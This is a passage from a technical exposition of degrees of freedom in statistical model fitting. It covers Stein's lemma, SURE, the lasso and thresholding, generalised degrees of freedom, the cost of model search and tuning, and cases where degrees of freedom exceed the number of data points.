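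Least squares shows why. If h is the diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ, the full prediction is μ̃ᵢ + h(yᵢ − μ̃ᵢ), so the cross-validation correction is (2h − h²)(yᵢ − μ̃ᵢ)². Its average over the draws is (2h − h²)σ², while the covariance penalty is 2hσ². For the straight line through ten equally spaced points, the average correction and the penalty are 0.195σ² and 0.206σ² at the two middle points, where h is 0.103, and 0.571σ² and 0.690σ² at the two ends, where h is 0.345. The cross-validation correction contains the square of one random draw, while the penalty contains σ², the average of that square. Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao–Blackwellisation, after a theorem that it never increases the variance of an estimate.

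The transplant simulation gives an idea of the gain. Efron compared estimates of the total deviance over the 200 patients with the true value, which averaged about 214:

| Estimate | Root-mean-square miss |
|---|---|
| Training error, uncorrected | 54.2 |
| Cross-validation | 48.8 |
| Covariance penalty | 34.8 |

This comparison favours the covariance penalty because the bootstrap labels came from a logistic regression of the same form as the one that generated the data. With a wrong model for the labels, the penalty tends to be too small, while cross-validation stays nearly unbiased for new-input error whatever the true model. Zhang also objects that the 2004 result compares two estimates of the optimism, whereas an analyst wants the better estimate of the error itself, and the cross-validation estimate of error becomes less noisy as the sample grows. He adds that the bootstrap needs care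 with correlated data such as brain scans and financial time series. Efron replied that covariance penalties give better estimates but require stronger assumptions. *Cross-Validation and Cp Estimates* recommends them when a believable model of the labels is available.

Neither method measures the error of the particular model that was fitted. In Efron's 1986 experiment, the estimated optimism had a correlation of −0.84 with the actual optimism of each fitted rule. In 500 simulations based on the supernova data, cross-validation's error estimates averaged 1.07 and the true error averaged 1.02, but the correlation between the two across simulations was −0.175.

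## Degrees of freedom as sensitivity to the labels

The covariance definition requires many imagined sets of labels, but a more direct experiment needs only one. We raise a single label slightly, refit the model, and measure how far the prediction at that point moves. For a straight line fitted to ten equally spaced points, raising an end label by 0.1 raises the prediction there by 0.0345, while raising one of the two middle labels by 0.1 raises its prediction by only 0.0103. Dividing the change in each prediction by the change in its label gives a diagonal entry of the hat matrix, so the ten ratios add up to 2, the degrees of freedom of the line.

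For a nonlinear procedure, the ratio depends on the starting labels and on the size of the nudge. As the nudge shrinks, the ratio becomes the partial derivative ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ, the rate at which prediction i changes with label i while the other labels are held fixed. The sum of the n derivatives is the divergence of the fit. The divergence is calculated at one set of labels, whereas df averages over all the labels that the noise could have produced. Stein (1981), in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed that df is the average divergence if the noise is normal and the predictions do not jump as the labels change.

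### Stein's lemma

Take a single label y, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and write g(y) for the prediction as a function of that label. The normal density f has a convenient slope:

f′(y) = −((y − μ)/σ²) f(y).

The rest is integration by parts.

1. Write the covariance as an integral: Cov(y, g(y))/σ² = ∫ g(y) ((y − μ)/σ²) f(y) dy.
2. Replace ((y − μ)/σ²) f(y) with −f′(y), which gives −∫ g(y) f′(y) dy.
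3. Integrate by parts to move the derivative from f to g. This gives ∫ g′(y) f(y) dy, minus the value of g(y)f(y) at plus infinity, plus its value at minus infinity.
4. Drop the two end values, because the normal density falls to zero so fast that they vanish. What remains is the average of g′(y).

So Cov(y, g(y)) = σ²E[g′(y)]. With n labels and independent noise, the same argument applies to label i while the others are held still. Averaging over the other labels and adding up over the points gives

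df = E[Σᵢ ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ].

The lemma needs normal noise because the slope formula for f is special to the normal distribution. Suppose g(y) = y³, μ = 0 and σ² = 1. With normal noise, the covariance and the average derivative are both 3. If the noise is instead a coin flip between −1 and 1, the derivative is 3 at both values but the covariance is only 1, so the derivative overstates df threefold. (For linear smoothers the derivative is constant, and the shape of the noise does not matter.)

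The predictions must also be weakly differentiable, which Stein called "almost differentiable". *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* explains that, for almost every setting of the other labels, ŷᵢ must be an absolutely continuous function of yᵢ, meaning that the total change in ŷᵢ over any interval equals the integral of its derivative. This allows kinks but not jumps, because integrating the derivative leaves out any jump. The derivatives must also have a finite average size.

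### Stein's unbiased risk estimate

The average divergence still depends on the unknown true means, but the divergence at the observed labels does not, and it is an unbiased estimate of df. Tibshirani and Taylor (2011), in *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems*, explain that this is valuable because an estimate built directly on the covariance definition needs either the true means, which the analyst is trying to find, or the average prediction.

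Substituting the divergence for df in the optimism theorem gives Stein's unbiased risk estimate, known as SURE:

SURE = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − nσ² + 2σ² Σᵢ ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ.

The expected value of Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) is the expected total squared distance between the predictions and the true means. Adding nσ² to SURE and dividing by n gives an estimate of fixed-input error. For least squares, the divergence is p, and SURE divided by σ² is Mallows' Cp with a known noise variance.

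The James–Stein estimate shows what the formula can do. Suppose an analyst has n ≥ 3 labels with unrelated means and one observation of each. The obvious prediction for each mean is the label itself, with an expected total squared error of nσ². The James–Stein estimate multiplies every label by 1 − (n − 2)σ²/S, where S is the sum of the squared labels. Its residual sum of squares is (n − 2)²σ⁴/S and its divergence works out as n − (n − 2)²σ²/S. Therefore

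SURE = nσ² − (n − 2)²σ⁴/S.

The subtracted term is always positive, so the expected error is below nσ² whatever the true means are. The formula also shows that letting the labels set the amount of shrinkage adds degrees of freedom. If all the true means are zero, σ²/S averages 1/(n − 2), so the multiplier averages zero. Treating the multiplier as a constant would then give an estimate of about zero degrees of freedom, but the true value is 2 for any n.

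### Soft thresholding

The lasso is the best-known success of Stein's method. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|.

Ridge regression penalises squared coefficients, so its pull weakens as a coefficient approaches zero. The lasso's pull stays the same all the way down, which is why some coefficients end at exactly zero. In the simplest case, every label has its own coefficient and ŷᵢ = βᵢ. The lasso then treats each label separately, moving it towards zero by λ and stopping if it gets there:

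- if yᵢ > λ, the prediction is yᵢ − λ;
- if yᵢ lies between −λ and λ, the prediction is 0;
- if yᵢ < −λ, the prediction is yᵢ + λ.

This rule is soft thresholding. The prediction has kinks at ±λ but no jumps, and its derivative is 1 when the label is beyond the threshold and 0 when it is not. The divergence is therefore the number of non-zero predictions, and df is the expected number.

This is surprising, because the labels themselves decide which predictions are non-zero, and such a choice normally costs extra degrees of freedom. The procedure that returned a label unchanged if it was at least 2 away from zero, known as hard thresholding, did pay extra. With σ² = 1 and λ = 2, soft thresholding keeps the same labels but shrinks them:

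| True mean | Probability of a non-zero prediction | df if kept labels are unchanged | df if kept labels shrink by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Hard thresholding has extra degrees of freedom because its prediction jumps from 0 to 2 at the threshold. Shrinking every kept label by 2 removes this jump, so a label just past the threshold gets a prediction just above zero.

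The amounts match exactly. With σ = 1, the shift of λ towards zero lowers the covariance between label and prediction by

λ[φ(λ − μ) + φ(λ + μ)],

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. For λ = 2 this is 0.22 at a true mean of 0 and 0.80 at a true mean of 2, which are the differences between the last two columns. A procedure that shrank the kept labels by less than λ would leave part of the jump, and its df would exceed the expected number of non-zero predictions.

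The equality holds on average, but the count from a single data set can differ noticeably from the degrees of freedom. With λ = 1 and 100 labels that are pure noise with σ = 1, soft thresholding has 31.7 degrees of freedom, and the number of non-zero predictions has a standard deviation of 4.7 across data sets. SURE and the total squared distance between the predictions and the true means both average 15.1, but SURE has a standard deviation of 12.8. It is negative in about one data set in eight, even though a squared distance cannot be negative.

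### The lasso in regression

Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso*, proved that df is also exactly the expected number of non-zero coefficients in lasso regression, where the input variables may be correlated. They assumed that the inputs and λ are fixed in advance, that the noise is normal with equal variance, and that no input column is a linear combination of the others, which rules out p > n.

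To see why, let A be the set of variables with non-zero coefficients, X_A their columns, H_A the hat matrix of least squares on those columns, and s the list of the coefficients' signs. The lasso predictions are

ŷ = H_A y − λX_A(X_AᵀX_A)⁻¹s.

A small enough change to the labels leaves A and s the same, except at borderline labels, which have probability zero. The second term, which contains all the shrinkage, therefore has zero derivative. The first term is a projection, and its trace is the number of variables in A. Stein's lemma also requires the predictions to be continuous where A changes, and they are, because a variable enters or leaves the model with a coefficient of zero.

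Zou and colleagues checked the theorem on a diabetes study with ten measurements per patient, expanded to 64 variables by adding squares and products. Across 20,000 simulated sets of labels, the average number of non-zero coefficients matched the covariance df to within simulation error. They also proved that, with a fixed set of variables and λ growing in proportion to the sample size, the count from a single data set converges to df, except at penalties where a variable is about to enter or leave the model.

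The result makes the lasso fast to tune. As λ falls from a high value to zero, the set A changes at a finite number of values of λ, and the lowest corrected training error always occurs at one of them. The LARS algorithm finds them all with about as much computation as one least-squares fit. On the diabetes data, minimizing the corrected training error selected 7 of the 10 original variables and 15 of the 64 expanded ones. Minimizing BIC, a stricter criterion that replaces the factor 2 in the correction with log n, selected 7 and 11.

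The theorem no longer holds exactly if the analyst fixes the number of variables and lets the labels determine λ. In simulations with the 64 variables, Zou and colleagues found that the df of a lasso stopped at k variables differed from k by up to about 0.8. Efron's bootstrap estimate of 6.85 for a seven-variable lasso on the supernova data is consistent with this. Choosing λ by minimising SURE also makes λ depend on the labels, and Tibshirani and Rosset study how much the minimum then understates the error.

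With more variables than data points, the lasso may have several solutions with different numbers of non-zero coefficients. Tibshirani and Taylor proved that, for almost every set of labels, the columns used by each solution span the same subspace, and that df is the expected dimension of that subspace. Two identical columns therefore count once, however the lasso divides the coefficient between them. *The degrees of freedom of the Lasso for general design matrix* (2011) obtains the same value by counting the non-zero coefficients of one particular solution.

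Tibshirani and Taylor's theorem also covers variants of the lasso. The fused lasso penalises differences between neighbouring coefficients, which makes groups of neighbours exactly equal. Its degrees of freedom are the expected number of groups, even though the labels determine where each group begins and ends. Choosing the groups from the labels adds degrees of freedom, but shrinkage again offsets this, because the penalty pulls the groups' values towards each other.

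### When the fit jumps

The predictions of many procedures do jump as the labels change, and for these procedures the divergence can be badly wrong. For example, with a single label and σ = 1, a procedure might predict 1 if the label is positive and 0 otherwise. The divergence is then the derivative of the prediction with respect to the label, which is zero everywhere except at the jump. But if the label's true mean is 0, the covariance between the label and the prediction is 0.40.

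*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* gives the missing term. For a prediction g that depends on one label and jumps at certain points δ,

df = E[g′(y)] + (1/σ) Σ φ((δ − μ)/σ) × (height of the jump at δ),

with the sum running over the jumps. In the example the height is 1 and φ(0) = 0.40. Upward jumps add to df, and they add most when they are tall and close to the true mean. The same work extends the formula to predictions that depend on many labels, but finding all the jumps is then usually too hard for an exact calculation.

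Hansen and Sokol (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom for Nonlinear Least Squares Estimation*, consider any procedure that picks, from a fixed set of allowed prediction lists, the one closest to the labels. In least squares, for example, the allowed set is a flat subspace. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members, the average divergence equals df. For other sets, the average divergence can fall short of df but never exceed it. When it falls short, SURE underestimates the error on average. Hansen and Sokol left open how to estimate or bound the shortfall from data.

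Their worked example has two uncorrelated input variables, labels that are pure noise, and a procedure that keeps whichever variable fits better. The allowed set is a pair of perpendicular lines, so it is not convex. The divergence is 1 for every set of labels except exact ties, but df is 1 + 2/π, or about 1.64.

### Ye's generalised degrees of freedom

In 1998 the statistician Jianming Ye proposed a definition of sensitivity that allows jumps. It shifts the mean of a label rather than the label itself, and tracks the average prediction:

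GDF = Σᵢ ∂E[ŷᵢ]/∂μᵢ.

Averaging over the noise smooths out the jumps. In the example with predictions of 0 and 1, the average prediction is the probability that the label is positive. This is a smooth S-shaped function of the true mean, with a slope of 0.40 at a mean of zero.

With normal noise, GDF equals df for any procedure with finite covariances. The average prediction is an integral of ŷᵢ times the density of the labels, and the means appear only in the density. Differentiating the density with respect to μᵢ multiplies it by (yᵢ − μᵢ)/σ², so

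∂E[ŷᵢ]/∂μᵢ = E[ŷᵢ(yᵢ − μᵢ)]/σ² = Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)/σ².

When the noise is normal, Ye's generalized degrees of freedom (GDF) equals the covariance definition of df, even if the prediction is not differentiable. Many authors therefore use Ye's name for the covariance definition too, as *Degrees of Freedom* does. The two can differ when the noise is not normal. For example, if the prediction is y³ and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, GDF at a mean of zero is 3 and df is 1. The optimism theorem uses the covariance, so df gives the right correction to the training error in that case.

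Ye applied the definition to variable selection. Suppose the labels are pure noise, the p input variables are uncorrelated, and the analyst keeps the k variables that fit best. Because the true means are zero, df is the expected value of Σ yᵢŷᵢ, divided by σ². For a least-squares fit, Σ yᵢŷᵢ equals Σ ŷᵢ², which here is the sum of the k largest squared coefficients. So df is the expected sum of the k largest of p independent squared standard normal variables. Keeping the better of two useless variables uses 1.64 degrees of freedom, as Hansen and Sokol also found, and keeping the best of ten uses 3.80.

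Ye's other test case was the regression tree, which splits the inputs into regions by yes/no questions and predicts the average label in each region. Elder (2003), in *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, reran a version of this test. The true surface has two inputs and consists of flat steps that a tree with four splits can reproduce exactly. Elder drew 100 points from it and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. For trees and ensembles of different sizes, he measured how much GDF grew with each extra split:

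| Procedure | Two real inputs | Two real and eight useless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 3.67 | 4.96 |
| Average of five trees | 3.05 | 4.15 |

If the analyst had fixed the splits in advance, each would have added one degree of freedom, so the 3.67 comes mostly from choosing where to split. The eight useless inputs raise the figure, even when the final tree uses none of them, because they give the tree more ways to fit the noise. The five averaged trees were each fitted to a random resample of the data, a method called bagging. Their average would need many more regions than any one of them if it were written as a single tree, yet it has a lower GDF. According to Elder, this is why such ensembles can look complicated without overfitting.

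These GDF values come from a simulation that Ye devised, which treats the procedure as a black box:

1. Add a small amount of random normal noise to every label and refit.
2. Repeat many times, recording the new labels and the new predictions.
3. For each point, fit a straight line to its predictions plotted against its labels, and take the slope.
4. Add up the n slopes.

Elder used 50 repetitions and added noise half as large as the noise in the data. Because the nudges have a finite size, the refits can cross jumps that a derivative would miss. The estimate is only approximately unbiased, because the nudges start from the observed labels rather than the true means. The individual slopes show which points a model follows most closely. In a tree with three splits, a few points accounted for most of the GDF. With seven splits, more than the true surface needs, the sensitivity was spread over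 many more points.

Hauenstein, Wood and Dormann (2017), in *Computing AIC for black-box models using generalized degrees of freedom*, tested the method on several kinds of model, including small neural networks. With 250 simulated points and normal noise, its estimate for a linear model exactly equaled the number of parameters. Yes/no labels were harder because an analyst can only flip a 0 or a 1, not add a little noise to it. For some models, the estimate changed by a factor of two depending on how many labels were flipped at once.

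For random forests, which average many randomised trees, the estimates centred on zero. Hauenstein and colleagues suggest that the forest's own randomness outweighed the effect of the nudges. This explanation seems incomplete, because unrelated randomness would scatter the slopes without pulling their average to zero. The software may have predicted each training point using only the trees trained without it, which would leave the point's own label with almost no influence on its prediction.

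The method also takes a lot of computation. Hauenstein and colleagues needed about 100 repetitions for a stable estimate, or 25,000 model fits for the 250 points. Ten-fold cross-validation repeated 100 times takes 1,000 fits, and it also worked for yes/no labels, so they recommend cross-validation instead.

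## What searching over models costs, and where degrees of freedom mislead

Suppose an analyst has 100 labels that are pure noise with σ = 1, gives each label its own coefficient, and keeps only the coefficients whose labels are more than 2 away from zero. Each label passes that threshold 4.55% of the time, so the analyst keeps about 4.6 coefficients on average. Soft thresholding moves each kept coefficient 2 closer to zero, while hard thresholding leaves it unchanged. Both keep the same coefficients, but hard thresholding has almost six times as many degrees of freedom.

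| | Soft thresholding | Hard thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of coefficients kept | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| df | 4.55 | 26.15 |
| Expected total squared error on the training labels | 92.05 | 73.85 |
| Expected total squared error on fresh labels | 101.15 | 126.15 |

In each column the two errors differ by 2df, as the optimism theorem requires. An analyst who corrected the hard-thresholded fit for 4.55 parameters would add 9.1 to its training error and get about 83. That is lower than the expected error of 100 from predicting zero everywhere, but the fit's real error on fresh labels is 126.

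The figure of 26.15 takes a short calculation. When the true mean is zero, the covariance between a label y and its prediction is the average of their product. Hard thresholding at t predicts y when |y| > t and 0 otherwise, so the product is y² beyond the threshold and 0 inside it. Integrating by parts gives its average:

E[y ŷ] = P(|y| > t) + 2tφ(t),

where φ is the standard normal density. At t = 2 this is 0.0455 + 0.2160 = 0.2615 per label, or 26.15 for 100 labels. The survivors are the labels with the most noise. Their squares average 5.75, whereas the square of a label picked in advance averages 1.

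For true means μᵢ and any noise variance, the same calculation gives

df = expected number kept + (t/σ) Σᵢ [φ((t − μᵢ)/σ) + φ((t + μᵢ)/σ)].

The second term is the effect of the jump at the threshold, which soft thresholding avoids.

### Search degrees of freedom

*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* gives the name "search degrees of freedom" to this second term and extends the idea to any procedure that selects variables. Take the variables that the procedure selected and refit them by ordinary least squares, without any shrinkage. The search degrees of freedom are the df of this refitted procedure minus the expected number of selected variables. (If some of the selected variables are redundant, the dimension they span replaces their number.)

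Ridge regression keeps every variable whatever the labels are, so its search degrees of freedom are zero. For a procedure that already uses least squares on the variables it selects, search degrees of freedom are df minus the expected number of selected variables. The lasso has positive search degrees of freedom, even though its shrinkage offsets the effect of the search on its df. In the example with 100 noise labels, soft and hard thresholding both have 21.6 search degrees of freedom.

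Best subset selection is the most thorough search. It considers every combination of variables and keeps the one that minimises ½RSS + λ × (number of variables). If the input columns are perpendicular and have length 1, this amounts to hard thresholding the least-squares coefficients at √(2λ), so the formula above gives its df exactly. For 100 variables, 100 data points and σ = 1:

| True coefficients | Average number selected | Search degrees of freedom | df |
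|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 31.7 | 48.4 | 80.1 |
| Ten equal to 8, the rest zero | 5 | 31.9 | 36.9 |
| Ten equal to 8, the rest zero | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| All equal to 8 | 50 | 319 | 369 |

The first row is the maximum for pure noise, which is surprising because there are more subsets of 50 variables than of any other size. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* offers only a tentative explanation, but the formula gives a simpler one. Each coefficient contributes the height of its jump, t, times the density of labels at the threshold. When the threshold is low, the jumps are small, and when it is high, few labels are near it. The product is largest at t = σ, where 31.7% of useless variables pass.

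The two middle rows describe the same data, with ten strong variables and 90 useless ones. A ten-variable model almost always contains the ten strong variables, so noise in the labels has almost no effect on the choice. A five-variable model must leave out five strong variables, and which five it leaves out depends on the noise. Doubling the model from five variables to ten therefore lowers its df from 37 to 10.

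In the last row, df is 369 with only 100 data points. A model that reproduces every training label exactly has 100.

No such formula exists for correlated variables. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* simulated 20 data points with ten variables in two correlated groups. When best subset selection kept slightly fewer than three variables on average, it used about 9 degrees of freedom, nearly the 10 that least squares uses on all the variables. In these and most of the other simulations, the lasso had fewer search degrees of freedom than best subset selection. The two had similar search degrees of freedom when the selected set was small and every variable had a real effect. Hansen and Sokol proved that the search degrees of freedom of best subset selection are always positive, as simulations had long suggested.

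### Tuning as a search

An analyst who fits a procedure at many settings and keeps the one with the lowest corrected training error has also used the labels to choose a model. SURE is unbiased at any setting fixed in advance, but the lowest of many such estimates is usually too low. Tibshirani and Rosset call the average shortfall "excess optimism". It equals 2σ²/n times the excess degrees of freedom, which are the df of the whole procedure, including tuning, minus the average df estimate at the chosen setting. They conjecture that excess optimism is never negative.

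The excess can be small. Suppose the analyst shrinks n labels by dividing them all by 1 + s and chooses s by minimising SURE. For a fixed s, df is n/(1 + s). If S is the sum of the squared labels, the chosen s multiplies every label by 1 − nσ²/S, or by zero if that is negative, which is almost the James–Stein estimate. As with that estimate, using the labels to choose the amount of shrinkage adds to the divergence, here by 2nσ²/S. Since the multiplier is positive only when S exceeds nσ², the excess is at most 2 degrees of freedom, however many labels there are.

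Excess optimism also limits how much worse the tuned procedure can be than the best fixed setting. At any fixed setting, the average of SURE equals the true error, up to a constant that is the same for all settings. The average of the lowest SURE value can't exceed the lowest of these averages. Adding the excess optimism to the average of the lowest value gives the true error of the tuned procedure, so

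error of the tuned procedure ≤ error at the best fixed setting + excess optimism.

In the shrinkage example, tuning therefore adds at most 4σ² to the total squared error over all n points.

Choosing variables can use far more degrees of freedom than choosing an amount of shrinkage. Breiman estimated that picking the subset with the lowest Cp from p uncorrelated, useless variables has a total excess optimism of about 0.84pσ², or 0.42 degrees of freedom per variable. The hard-thresholding formula gives the same figure. With 100 useless variables, the rule's cut-off of √2 selects about 16, and the procedure uses about 42 more degrees of freedom than the number of variables selected. If the analyst instead fixes the order of the variables beforehand and uses the labels only to decide how many to keep, Tibshirani and Rosset show that the excess is at most 10 when there is no signal, however long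 the list is.

Their upper bounds for data with a signal contained a mistake, which Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021) corrected in *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"*. The calculation left out the covariance between the noise and the part of the true signal that the selected model captures. This term can be large, although it is zero when there is no signal, the case that the bound of 10 covers. Let M be the number of candidate models and r the total squared distance between the best candidate's predictions and the true means, averaged over the noise and divided by σ². When r is larger than log M, the corrected bound on the excess is a constant times √(r log M). The excess is therefore small compared with r if log M is much smaller than r, so the original conclusion still holds in a slightly weaker form. The paper also extends it from subsets of variables to general linear smoothers,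 including nearest-neighbour methods with a tuned k.

Tuned ridge regression is harder to analyse, even though ridge is a linear smoother at every fixed λ. SURE can have two local minima as a function of λ, and a small change in one label can switch which is lower. The predictions then jump, so Stein's formula no longer gives df. Tibshirani and Rosset left this case open, but they describe a bootstrap estimate of the excess that worked reasonably well in their experiments.

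### Randomised search

If choosing the best-fitting model uses degrees of freedom, a restricted search should use fewer. Random forests add such a restriction to bagging by letting each tree choose from only a random subset of the variables at each split, often a third of them.

Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, measured how this fraction affects df. They simulated data from three linear models, with 10, 100 and 1,000 variables, and from one nonlinear model, each with a signal variance 3.52 times the noise variance. They used 500 simulated data sets to estimate the covariance between labels and predictions, for fractions of 0.1, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 (plain bagging) and for trees of many sizes. Every forest had more df than the maximum number of leaves (final regions) per tree. At every tree size, df rose with the fraction, so bagging always had more than an ordinary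 random forest. The pattern was almost the same when the signal variance was only 0.09 times the noise variance.

Lower df helps most when the data are noisy. Mentch and Zhou compared bagging with forests that consider a third of the variables at each split, at ten signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6. The forests predicted new cases better when the signal was weak, but bagging overtook them as it grew stronger. The best fraction of variables to consider also rose with the signal. These results undercut the common belief that random forests are simply better than bagging. Whether df fully explains how forests perform is disputed. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) shows that df does not always track how well a forest predicts.

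Trees are difficult to analyse exactly, so Chen, Klusowski and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search*, studied forward selection (forward stepwise regression). This method starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the training error most, until it has k. In the randomised version, each step chooses from only m randomly drawn variables, and the final prediction is the average over many runs.

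A small example shows why randomisation can lower df. Suppose k = 1 and there are ten uncorrelated variables, all useless. Ordinary forward selection keeps the best of the ten, which uses 3.80 degrees of freedom. Randomised selection averages many runs, each choosing from m random variables. Because covariance is linear, the df of this average is the average df of the runs. That is 1.64 with m = 2, where each run picks the better of two variables, and 1 with m = 1, where there is no search.

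For uncorrelated variables, Chen and colleagues prove that df never rises as m falls, provided that each step of ordinary forward selection adds no more degrees of freedom than the step before. This condition holds when all the true coefficients are small relative to the noise. If one variable has a strong effect, the rest have none, and k = 1, ordinary forward selection picks the strong variable nearly every time and uses about one degree of freedom. Randomisation raises df in this case, because a randomised run sometimes has to choose from a set that lacks the strong variable, and then picks the best of the useless ones. If γ is the fraction of variables eligible at each step and p is the number of variables, the strong variable is missing with probability 1 − γ, and each time it is missing adds about 2 log p degrees of freedom.

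Their simulations used correlated variables, which the theorem does not cover. They drew 1,000 data sets at each of three signal-to-noise ratios and chose m by cross-validation. Each data set had 1,000 points and 100 variables, ten of which affected the response. At ratios of 0.05 and 0.25, randomised selection had lower df and lower fixed-input error at every model size from 1 to 20. At a ratio of 1, its df was higher near the true size of ten variables, and its fixed-input error was higher at exactly ten but lower at every other size.

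These results weaken the comparison with ridge regression, which always fits the training data less closely as its df falls. Chen and colleagues show that randomised selection can lower the training error without raising df, because the average of many runs can include more than k variables.

### More degrees of freedom than data points

Janson and colleagues argue that these large and erratic values make "degrees of freedom" a bad name. Their main example has two labels, both with true mean A and noise variance 1, and two variables, one for each label. The analyst keeps whichever one-variable model fits better. When A is large, that model predicts the larger label exactly and predicts 0 for the other.

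The calculated df is far outside the range of 1 to 2 that we might expect because the final model has one coefficient and the full model has two.

1. Let M be the larger of the two noise terms. When A is large, both labels are almost certainly positive, so the procedure predicts A + M at one point and 0 at the other.
2. The noise has mean zero and σ² = 1, so df is the average of the noise times the prediction, summed over both points. This is E[M(A + M)] = A·E[M] + E[M²].
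3. The larger of two independent standard normal variables averages 1/√π = 0.5642, and its square averages 1.

So df ≈ 1 + 0.5642A, which has no upper limit.

| True mean A of both labels | df of the better one-variable model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 3.82 |
| 10 | 6.64 |
| 100 | 57.4 |
| 10,000 | 5,643 |

Janson and colleagues simulated the last case 100,000 times and estimated 5,630 degrees of freedom, with a standard error of 26. The predictions are close to either (10,000, 0) or (0, 10,000), and noise of size 1 determines which. The term that grows, 0.5642A, is the covariance that Cauchois and colleagues restored to the excess degrees of freedom.

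Janson and colleagues showed that a smaller model can use more degrees of freedom than the full one even in ordinary regression. They simulated 50 data points with 15 variables that all mattered, where the true means had a standard deviation of 7 and the noise a standard deviation of 1. The full model uses exactly 15 degrees of freedom, but best subset selection and forward stepwise regression both used more than 15 at several subset sizes below 15. The example is less typical than it looks, because they tried a few sets of inputs before finding one where the degrees of freedom clearly fell as the model grew. The signal variance is also 49 times the noise variance, and strong signals make the jumps in the fit larger.

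Their general theorem concerns least squares over a closed, non-convex set of allowed predictions. For any such set, some list of true means makes df grow without limit as the noise shrinks to zero. The proof uses the fact that a closed set that is not convex always leaves some point with two nearest members. If the true means sit at that point, even tiny noise determines which of the two the procedure predicts. The predictions vary by a fixed distance while the noise has size σ, so the covariance between the two is proportional to σ. Dividing by σ² makes df proportional to 1/σ.

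Kaufman and Rosset (2013), in *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?*, give an example with only two allowed predictions. A label has mean 0 and noise with standard deviation 0.1, and the procedure must predict −1 or 1, whichever is closer to the observed label. This procedure has about 8 degrees of freedom, while one that may predict any number reproduces the label and has only 1.

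### When more regularisation raises df

Convex sets do not have these jumps, but Kaufman and Rosset show that df can still rise when the analyst regularises more. For example, let two labels be the coordinates of a point in the plane, with the first spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the second always 2. One procedure predicts the nearest point on the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and another predicts the nearest point in the disk of radius 1 around the origin. The segment lies inside the disk, so the first procedure is more restricted. But projecting onto the segment copies the first label exactly, while projecting onto the disk pulls the point towards the centre and roughly halves its sideways movement. The fixed-input optimism is 0.333 for the segment and 0.156 for the disk.

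Kaufman and Rosset's lasso example has three input variables and 1,001 data points. Its df is higher at a penalty of λ = 0.5 than at λ = 0.1, in 5,000 simulations and by two methods of calculation. This can happen because a variable can drop out of the lasso model as the penalty falls. A penalty of 0.5 is useless for these data because it gives both higher training error and larger optimism than 0.1. They regard such cases as typical for the lasso, though they built the inputs for this one deliberately.

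The ridge example is more contrived. With a fixed penalty λ and equal noise variances, df can only fall as λ rises. Another way to fit ridge is to limit the sum of squared coefficients to a fixed budget. On any one data set, a given budget produces the same fit as some penalty, but that penalty depends on the labels, so the two are different fitting procedures. Kaufman and Rosset use two labels with noise variances of 0.1 and 3 and restrict the predictions to a flat ellipse that grows with the budget. The optimism rises until the ellipse is about 2.4 times its original size, then falls until the experiment stops at ten times the original size.

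Kaufman and Rosset also prove that, when the noise is normal with equal variance, least squares under a convex constraint never has more degrees of freedom than unconstrained least squares on the same p variables. The unconstrained prediction can move in only p independent directions, and the constrained prediction is the point of the allowed set nearest to it. Projecting onto a convex set never moves two points further apart, so each direction contributes at most 1 to the divergence, and the total is at most p. This covers the budget versions of ridge regression and the lasso. Among such models, a more regularised one can still have more degrees of freedom than a less regularised one.

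They prove a stronger result for linear smoothers with symmetric hat matrices, including penalised ridge regression and smoothing splines. Suppose one such smoother always fits at least as closely as another because it chooses its fit from a convex set that is always at least as large. Then it also has at least as many degrees of freedom.

### Optimism and model size

These examples are all consistent with the optimism theorem. With two labels of true mean 10,000, the better one-variable model has an expected total squared error of 99,988,717 on the training labels and 100,000,003 on fresh ones. The difference is 11,286, twice the model's 5,643 degrees of freedom. An analyst who assumed one or two degrees of freedom would correct for almost none of this difference.

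Even so, the correction is only about 0.01% of the error. Nearly all the error comes from predicting 0 for a label near 10,000, which would be a mistake even without noise. The full two-variable model can reproduce any pair of labels, yet it has only 2 degrees of freedom and an expected error of 4 on fresh labels. Measured by degrees of freedom, the far more restricted model would be thousands of times more flexible than the full one.

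Janson and colleagues accept that df measures optimism by definition, but object that the name suggests the size of a model. They also call it misleading to treat df as a measure of overfitting, because a larger model always fits the training data at least as closely as a smaller model nested in it. They are right if overfitting means how closely a model can follow the labels. If it means the gap between training error and fixed-input error, df still measures it exactly, and a large value is a warning that the predictions depend on a choice between nearly tied models.

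Kaufman and Rosset compare df with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class of yes/no rules can label in every possible way. The VC dimension never falls when the class grows. But it depends only on the class, not on the data source or on how a rule is chosen from the class. The bounds it gives on prediction error cover the worst case and are often very loose.

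## Other measures of flexibility: loss curvature and the ability to fit random labels

Most measures of flexibility used for neural networks belong to two families. Curvature counts depend on how steeply the training loss rises as a network's weights move away from their fitted values. Capacity measures, which include the VC dimension, depend on which labels a class of models could fit. Degrees of freedom, by contrast, depend only on how the predictions of one fitting procedure vary with the labels. For linear regression, the curvature count equals the degrees of freedom, which explains much of the confusion between them.

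### Counting curved directions

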